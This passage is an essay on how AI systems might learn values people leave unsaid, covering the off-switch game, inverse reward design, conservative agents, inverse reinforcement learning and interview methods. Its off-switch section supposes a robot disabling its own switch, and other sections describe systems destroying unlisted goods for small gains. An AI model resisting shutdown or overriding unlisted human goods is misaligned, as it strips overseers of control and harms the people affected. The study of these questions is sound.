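In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace objects that such examples set a whole component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about small errors. She compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but a system trained on photographs hardly ever does. She argues that forgetting boredom is likewise a mistake people make when they write down human values from memory. People's values also differ,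 so a system need not match anyone's exactly. Grace thinks the question is how close a system's values must be, which nobody knows.

Her comparison works for boredom, which people often complain about, but less well for things they take for granted. Nearly every photograph of a face includes the nose, whether or not the photographer finds it interesting. If photographers usually cropped out noses because everyone knew what they looked like, a system trained on the photographs might draw them too small. Family dinners are more like the cropped noses. A large model would probably infer that people value them, as it can infer the colour of bananas, but it might still give them too little weight. Based on the calculations above, the resulting loss could be modest or very large.

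Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, defend a version of the product view. They suggest that the value of the future may depend on many factors multiplied together. If there were ten factors and each reached 90 per cent of its best level, the future would have only about 35 per cent of its possible value. They imagine a world of abundance in which people are happy, free and at peace, and argue that it could still lose most of its possible value through one moral mistake. For example, diversity might matter a great deal, yet people there might live nearly identical lives. Because these people get what they want, they may have no complaint.

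A narrow target doesn't make failure certain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for flight. However, engineers could see when a plane failed to leave the ground, and the loss of a good that nobody mentions may be much harder to notice.

### Uncertainty about the objective

People often give each other incomplete instructions. An employee told to increase sales knows he shouldn't ring customers at midnight, even if nobody says so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that human contracts are usually incomplete and rely on an outside structure, such as law and social norms, to support them. They want AI systems to interpret instructions in light of that structure, as people do. Language models have an advantage here because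 people have written down so much law and etiquette. But etiquette doesn't settle whether a sales call is worth interrupting a particular family's supper, so a system needs some way to act well when it may be wrong.

One proposal is to make it uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person knows what the action is worth to them, $U$, and allows it only when $U$ is positive, then

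$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the highest expected value the robot can get by deciding alone. Suppose the assistant assigns a 60 per cent chance to moving dinner for a sales call making the family better off by 3, and a 40 per cent chance to it making them worse off by 4. Moving dinner has an expected value of 0.2. Asking first has an expected value of 1.8, because the family would refuse in the bad case.

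This protects dinner only because the assistant thinks moving it might do harm. If dinner is missing from the values it attributes to the family, it expects a gain of 3 from the call whether or not it asks. Asking then has no advantage, and even a slight interruption is a reason not to ask. Uncertainty about weights therefore helps with goods the assistant underweights, but for goods it has left out, it needs a more general doubt about whether its list is complete.

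*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) shows how that might work. A designer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it in places without lava, so her stated reward never mentions lava. The robot treats that reward as evidence of what she wants in the conditions she had in mind, and avoids risks in conditions the evidence doesn't cover. So it avoided lava when it encountered it, even in versions where Alice had given it no way to label it as lava.

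The protection works best for things the designer never encountered, such as lava, and less well for things so familiar that she didn't think about them, such as supper. If Alice tested a calendar assistant on hundreds of weeks that included suppers, and never objected when it moved them, the same reasoning would suggest that she didn't mind.

The person who is asked also has to know the answer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but that uncertainty is necessary for it to leave the switch alone if the human is less rational. A busy father might also say "fine" to the change affecting family dinners because he hasn't thought about what he would miss, and the assistant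 would count his answer as evidence that dinner matters little.

### Leaving things as they are

A cautious system could avoid changing anything outside its task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system keeps every unlisted attribute constant, and its objective is correct for the listed ones, any gain on the objective is a real gain. Suppose the man now spends seven hours on work, three on hobbies, two on rest and four with his family, for a total of 7.8. A system whose objective omits family time, but which leaves those four hours alone, can still raise the total to 8 by dividing the other 12 hours equally among work, hobbies and rest.

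Keeping things as they are by default is the best protection for a good that nobody mentions, because it works without anyone mentioning the good. The current arrangement is also some evidence of what people want. But it can be hard to decide what counts as a change. An assistant might keep a family's dinner at seven but send the father 11 messages during it. The calendar would look the same, but the family would lose its unhurried half hour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that holding a large and unknown set of attributes steady is hard.

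Caution also protects only what people already have. If a widower has no company, a cautious system would leave him without it. And some tasks are requests for change, such as planning a move to another city. The person moving has to rebuild nearly every habit, so the system has no neutral option.

### Correcting the system in time

People can also change an objective as they see its effects, but in the theorem the robot's objective is fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also study a version in which the person can revise the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a great deal of something the objective leaves out for a tiny gain in something it includes. The only guaranteed protection is to switch the robot off at once.

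The result improves if the robot wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from unlisted attributes goes to listed ones. The person should then list the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. For the man with 16 hours, the value of a little extra family time is

$$\frac{d}{dh}\sqrt{h} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{h}}$$

which is 0.25 per hour when he has four hours and 0.5 when he has one. As family time shrinks, each further loss hurts more, until it belongs on the list. If the robot moves slowly enough between revisions, small steps like these reliably make the person better off. If it also keeps unlisted attributes constant, and the person lists the most and least pressing ones each time, the process leads to the best possible state.

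Real people don't have that formula in front of them. A slow loss gives them time to react, but they may not notice it. If an assistant cut two minutes from the man's daily family time each week, all four hours would be gone in 120 weeks, and he might adapt along the way. A sudden loss is more likely to produce a complaint, but the complaint may come too late if a child has already left home.

People who complain also have to identify the right cause. The candle buyers who had lost their sense of smell blamed the candles, and a man who feels low after two years without family suppers might blame his job. A toddler who misses her father can cry, but she can't ask for his calendar to be changed.

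The problem would be much smaller if people could see everything the system did and knew. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites a result from economics that an employer could write a contract that perfectly controlled even an agent with conflicting aims, if the agent had no private information. A log of the assistant's decisions would help, but it might record only "filled free slot, 7 p.m.". A time-use diary, kept for a few days before the assistant starts and again every few months, could reveal more, because it would show time taken from supper even if nobody had thought to put supper on a list. Somebody would still have to ask the family whether they wanted that time back.

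## Learning values without asking people to put them into words

Suppose a father can say only that family dinner is "nice", but turns down overtime to get home for it. When his boss offers £20 he nearly always refuses, at £60 he refuses about half the time, and at £150 he stays. Somebody who watched him for a few months could infer, without asking him to put it into words, that going home was worth about £60 an evening to him. Text seldom reveals weights like this.

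Researchers have proposed several ways to learn from evidence of this kind, though words come back into most of them sooner or later.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner instead receives a record of what somebody did in each situation and a description of how actions change the world. It then looks for the reward function that best explains the behaviour.

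To do this, it needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one is noisy rationality, which gives the probability that a person takes action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$. With two options, this is the formula that reward models use for pairs of answers. People choose almost at random between options that are about equally good, and nearly always take one that is much better. The father fits this pattern, since his choice is a coin toss at £60 and predictable at £20.

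To separate the appeal of family dinner from the other attractions of home, the learner needs to observe evenings when the family is away. If the father accepts overtime on those evenings, he was not refusing it on the others just to be at home. But the reward function is often a weighted sum of features, and someone has to choose the features. If they include "at home" and "at work" but not who else is there, the learner can't assign a weight to his family's company, however many evenings it observes.

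The learner can also misjudge what else a person could have done. A woman who never takes a bath may dislike baths, or she may live in a flat without a bathtub. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) tested such errors on simulated people, who in one task steered towards a goal and tried to avoid lava that they could see only from nearby. Robots that overestimated people's options became risk-seeking, and robots that underestimated them became risk-averse. Overestimating people's options could also lead a learner to conclude that a cleaner who works nights doesn't care about family dinners.

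### Values and mistakes can fit the same behaviour

Noisy rationality allows for random slips, but people also make the same mistakes again and again. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer if it doesn't assume in advance how rational a person is. They divide the person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy, or rule for what to do in each situation. The learner can observe only the policy $\pi$, where

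$$p(R) = \pi$$

Inferring both a person's reward function and their planner (how they turn rewards into actions) from their behavior is like trying to find two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function, because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that the learner knows exactly what they would do in every situation.

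Addiction shows why this matters. The smoker below is an invented case, but the first three rows follow pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct.

| What he wants | How he chooses | Cigarettes a day |
|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what he does | Always takes what he wants most now | 10 |
| To do anything else | Always takes what he wants least now | 10 |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | 10 |
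| To be healthy, with an occasional cigarette | Gives in to cravings | 10 |

An assistant that believed the first row would order more cigarettes, and one that believed the fourth would help him stop.

In such cases scientists often choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would favour the first three rows. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Once a program contains the policy, a few more lines give any of those three. The fourth must also specify how strong each craving is and when the person gives in to it. Their own example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version of about the same length, in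 which the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it.

The argument about simplicity is less secure than the theorem. It depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture. But the theorem by itself implies that a learner needs assumptions about human rationality that it can't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think people must share many of them because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

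Habit raises the same problem for goods that people take for granted. A man who has eaten with his family at seven for fifteen years may treasure the meal, or he may never have considered doing anything else. One could use the test suggested earlier for things people have lost, which is to wait until any craving has faded and then offer the thing again. But this test also relies on a normative assumption, that the later choice is a better guide to what the person values. Most people would accept that assumption for cigarettes, but they might be less sure about a widower who has lived alone for so long that he no longer wants visitors.

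The smoker may also do things that suggest he wants to quit, such as buying nicotine patches or asking his wife to hide the packet. Few people would explain these as things he enjoys for their own sake, but a learner could interpret them that way. Text helps here, because people write a great deal about wishing they behaved differently. A system could learn from writing which choices people tend to regret, and use the rest of their behaviour to estimate how much they value things.

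### What a room reveals

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an omission much like the ones in text. People who give a robot instructions easily forget preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. But people arrange the places where they live partly to suit themselves, so a robot can learn about those preferences from what it finds when it arrives.

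In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The vase is unbroken. The robot considers what Alice might have done before it arrived, and looks for the reward function $\theta$ that makes the present state $s_0$ most likely:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

Suppose Alice would break the vase on half her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and on one trip in 20 if she did. The chance that the vase survives ten trips is about 0.001 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. An unbroken vase is therefore about 600 times as likely if she cares, so the robot walks round it.

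The robot learns much less about the carpet, because the room would look the same whether or not Alice had walked on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a different carpet, which would show footprints. If that carpet is pristine, people have probably avoided walking on it. The robot can infer a preference from the state of a room only if ignoring that preference would have changed how the room looks.

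Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds. In one, the robot had no instructions, found two apples in a basket near some trees, and carried on harvesting. In another, a toy train was running and one of its two batteries had gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the other battery. Two other methods, which penalised side effects, let the train stop when the instructions didn't mention it. Inferring preferences therefore has an advantage over leaving things as they are, because it can allow changes that people want.

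However, the robot also inferred that Alice didn't want batteries, because using them up looks almost the same as disliking them. By similar reasoning, a half-empty box of painkillers might suggest that its owner dislikes painkillers. In another world, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. This happened because the robot knew where Alice had started. Without that knowledge, it would also have considered pasts in which she had to avoid the vase.

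The researchers also told the robot how its world worked and which features to consider, including the number of broken vases, so they had already identified vases as something that might matter. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, relaxed these requirements by having the system learn its own features and a model for simulating actions backwards. The system could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state. A kitchen is a harder case because its contents depend on several people, a landlord and a budget.

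Some things that people value without saying so leave evidence in their homes. Four worn chairs suggest shared meals, thick bedroom curtains suggest that somebody values sleep, and a stair gate suggests worry about a toddler. Two cups in the sink suggest company but don't show whether anybody was in a hurry, and a hug leaves no trace. A family whose members are still speaking after forty years is a little like the unbroken vase. A system that knew how easily families fall out might infer that somebody had been tactful.

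### Ratings, sensors and cameras

A model could be trained directly on experience-sampling data, using the activity and rating a person reports at each prompt to predict how that person will feel during an activity. Phone studies have collected such ratings from thousands of people, so scale isn't the main difficulty. But work and childcare get low ratings and sleep gets none, so an assistant trained to maximise the ratings might recommend watching television over bathing the children.

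Prompting people at random times would also miss most brief pleasures. Somebody who has four five-second hugs a day spends 20 of about 54,000 waking seconds being hugged. Only about one random prompt in 2,700 would arrive during a hug, and it would probably interrupt the hug.

Wearable sensors can record pulse, movement and skin conductance without interrupting anyone. They are most promising for measuring sleep and effort, such as carrying shopping upstairs. They are less informative about whether an experience is good, because a pulse can rise during a quarrel, a hug or a climb. A developer could ask the wearer how each moment felt and train the system on the answers, but would then be relying on ratings again.

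First-person video records more of the setting. Ego4D, a research collection released in 2022, contains about 3,670 hours of video from cameras worn by 931 people in nine countries. Annotators added millions of short sentences about what the wearers were doing. The 11-camera office study described earlier also focused on which activities took place and when. Recognising that a woman is making tea does little to show what the tea, or the person she is making it for, means to her.

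The anthropologist Clifford Geertz illustrated the difficulty with a wink and a twitch. The eyelid moves the same way in both, but only the wink is a message. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, apply his example to language models. They accept that audio and video may capture more of a culture's context, but say that someone still has to decide which context matters. A film of four people eating in silence, for example, could show a contented family or one in the middle of an argument.

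Recording daily life intrudes heavily on privacy because many of the goods that people rarely write about are found in kitchens, bedrooms and sickrooms. One person's camera also records everyone else at the table, including a toddler who can't consent and a guest nobody thought to ask. People may talk less freely when they know they are being recorded, so the camera could spoil the unhurried company it was meant to measure. A mother's employer might also be interested in the data an assistant uses to detect that she is exhausted.

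A device could reduce the risk by analysing the video at home and keeping only a summary. Its designers would then have to decide in advance what the summary should include.

### Fieldwork, photographs and richer annotation

An ethnographer spends months or years with a group and produces a detailed account of its life. Geertz called the aim thick description, an account of both what people do and what their actions mean to them. Unlike a camera, an ethnographer can ask why people are silent at dinner, or learn a rule by breaking it. She may also eat the food and sit in the heat, so she has some direct experience of bodily goods.

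Orlowski and colleagues want developers to use such methods for both training and evaluation, and to focus on particular settings instead of whole cultures. Their paper is a position paper, so it doesn't show that models trained this way do better. Fieldwork is also slow. As with earlier visitors' accounts, the researcher may notice a wedding more readily than a supper like the ones she eats at home.

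Photo elicitation needs less time. An interviewer asks somebody to talk about a photograph, often one they took themselves. A picture of a kitchen table might lead a woman to mention who sits where and whose chair is now empty. Cultural probes are even less structured. In the late 1990s, the designers Bill Gaver, Tony Dunne and Elena Pacenti gave older people in three European communities packets of postcards, maps and disposable cameras with unusual tasks to complete. They wanted inspiration more than data, so they did not intend the results to be a representative record of anyone's values.

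In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues note that methods such as photo elicitation are harder for machines to read and for researchers to scale up than simple rankings. They propose situated annotation, in which people giving feedback also record their situation and their reasons. In their example, a rater under acute stress prefers a sympathetic answer to a practical one. Without a record of the stress, training may treat this as a preference for sympathy in every situation.

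For the question about an evening job, the record could include whether the rater has children and has ever worked shifts. That would help a model learn when dinners matter, if at least one answer mentioned them. Arzberger and colleagues have not tested the proposal. Their definition of a situation covers an almost unlimited number of factors, from culture to mood, so any practical record would include only a few.

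### Showing people something slightly wrong

An expert may recognise a mistake without being able to state the standard it breaks. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops that drew on this ability in senior editors at a Nordic online encyclopedia, which was developing a chatbot. The first workshop, in late 2025, produced general aims but few usable standards. For the second, in spring 2026, four editors each chose three of 20 real answers from a prototype and edited them as they would in their ordinary work. They then discussed their changes and agreed on a list of principles.

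The researchers also brought four answers that they had deliberately made unsuitable in style. One told a story in a popular science style, and another used emojis like a social media post. The editors thought the answers contained the right information, but one said "the tone is off somehow". The editors objected to addressing readers directly, to figurative language and to guesses about what readers were like. Style had come up in both workshops, but the editors stated these limits only after seeing answers that crossed them.

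The result was a written standard with five values and 12 rules, and the developers changed the chatbot's format to suit it. The study didn't test whether editors judged the new answers to be better. Only four editors took part in each workshop, and the encyclopedia's managers, who cared more about reaching young readers, could overrule them. Still, the study is direct evidence that concrete cases can bring out standards that discussion alone has missed.

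A researcher could try something similar with families by showing them plans for an evening. In one plan, everybody eats the same food at different times. In another, dinner lasts exactly 20 minutes, and in a third, the father takes a call during pudding. The families' objections might reveal what they value about dinner without anyone having to lose it. The researcher would still need to know what to change, but time-use diaries could help by showing what usually happens. She could then alter one regular detail at a time, including details nobody had thought of as valuable.

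### Interviews about real choices

Klingefjord and colleagues also start from cases, but use interviews. They had GPT-4 ask 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, what a chatbot should consider in one of three situations: a Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a son who won't do his homework, or somebody asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. If people answered with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask about a time when they had lived by the value behind it, or about somebody they admired and what that person would pay attention to.

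Each interview produces a values card, which lists what a person attends to when choosing and is more specific than a word such as "honesty". If the parent at dinner described the evening when she didn't ask about the exam, her card might list pauses before an answer or a bag dropped in the hall. The method could therefore recover some of the clues behind tacit knowledge, but only those she could notice and recall.

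GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the characters had become wiser. Where most agreed that they had, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second. The resulting network, called the moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97 per cent produced a card. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair position.

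The graph also gave weight to relevant experience. Women who had had or considered an abortion most often described a value called "informed autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people took part, because the ranking counts chains of links as well as direct votes. It fell slightly when only direct votes were counted. This is one value in one situation, but it suggests a large group can recognise what a smaller group has learned.

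Participants were almost equally likely to endorse values from their own situation (38.2 per cent) and from the other two situations (38.3 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely. It could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that people would endorse them in almost any situation.

People may also feel well represented even if some of their values are missing. The situations were deliberately divisive, so they gave people little reason to talk about rest or unhurried meals. GPT-4 wrote the questions, cards and stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive story might have swayed people. They had not yet trained a model on the graph. The interviews start from what people did, but the results are still text, and a card that mentions "pauses before an answer" leaves out how long a pause has to be before a parent should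 worry.

### Which missing goods each method could reach

No study has compared all these methods on the same people. The table gives a rough judgment of what each method could contribute, based on how it works and on the trials above.

| Method | Taken-for-granted goods | Tacit knowledge | Bodily goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Those people give something up for | Skilled acts, without the reasons | Through choices, such as a taxi instead of a walk |
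| State of a home | Those that leave a mark | Very little | Rest and warmth, but hardly any touch |
| Experience sampling | Those that last long enough | Very little | Feelings that last long enough |
| Sensors and video | How often they occur | Visible clues | Sleep and effort |
| Ethnography | Those the visitor notices | Some, through taking part | Some, through shared experience |
| Judging concrete cases | Those a case disturbs | Standards people recognise but can't state | Only as the case describes them |
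| Interviews about real choices | Those involved in the choice | Clues people can recall | Sensations people can describe |

Behaviour is the best source for correcting underweighted goods, because it can show what people give up. Slightly wrong cases and open interviews are better at finding goods that nobody has listed. A developer could combine these methods by using workshops to discover that a family cares about not being interrupted, then watching what its members do to avoid interruptions. Brief touch remains difficult for every method, because people give up nothing to hug, and a hug leaves no mark and ends before a phone could prompt them to report it.

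### From recordings to labels

Most training methods need the evidence in a simpler form, such as a score, a category or a sentence. Information theory sets a limit on what can survive this step. If $V$ is what a person values, $X$ is a recording of their evening and $L$ is a label made from the recording alone, then

$$I(V; L) \le I(V; X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The label can't reveal more than the recording did, and it will usually reveal less. If an unhurried supper and a tense one both become "family dinner, 45 minutes", a model trained only on the labels can't learn the difference from them.

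But labels reintroduce only part of the original loss. People write only about the evenings they think are worth describing, whereas an annotator can label every evening in the sample, however dull. That removes much of the bias in how often things appear, even if the labels are crude. A thousand entries for "family dinner" would at least show that the family eats together far more often than it has a row. The labels mainly lose the detail that made one dinner better than another, which is a serious loss for tacit knowledge.

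Developers could avoid some of it by training directly on choices, as Spangher and colleagues did, or on recordings or edited texts. But it is harder to check what a model trained this way has learned. People can read and dispute written values, which is why Klingefjord and colleagues want a graph that outsiders can audit, and why the encyclopedia's editors needed a document they could revise.

It would make sense to keep both where possible. The encyclopedia could train its chatbot on the editors' actual changes as well as their 12 rules, and ask the editors to decide when the two conflicted. A family has a harder choice, because keeping the original evidence may mean storing months of kitchen video. If it deletes the video and saves only the labels, nobody can later check whether the suppers were hurried.
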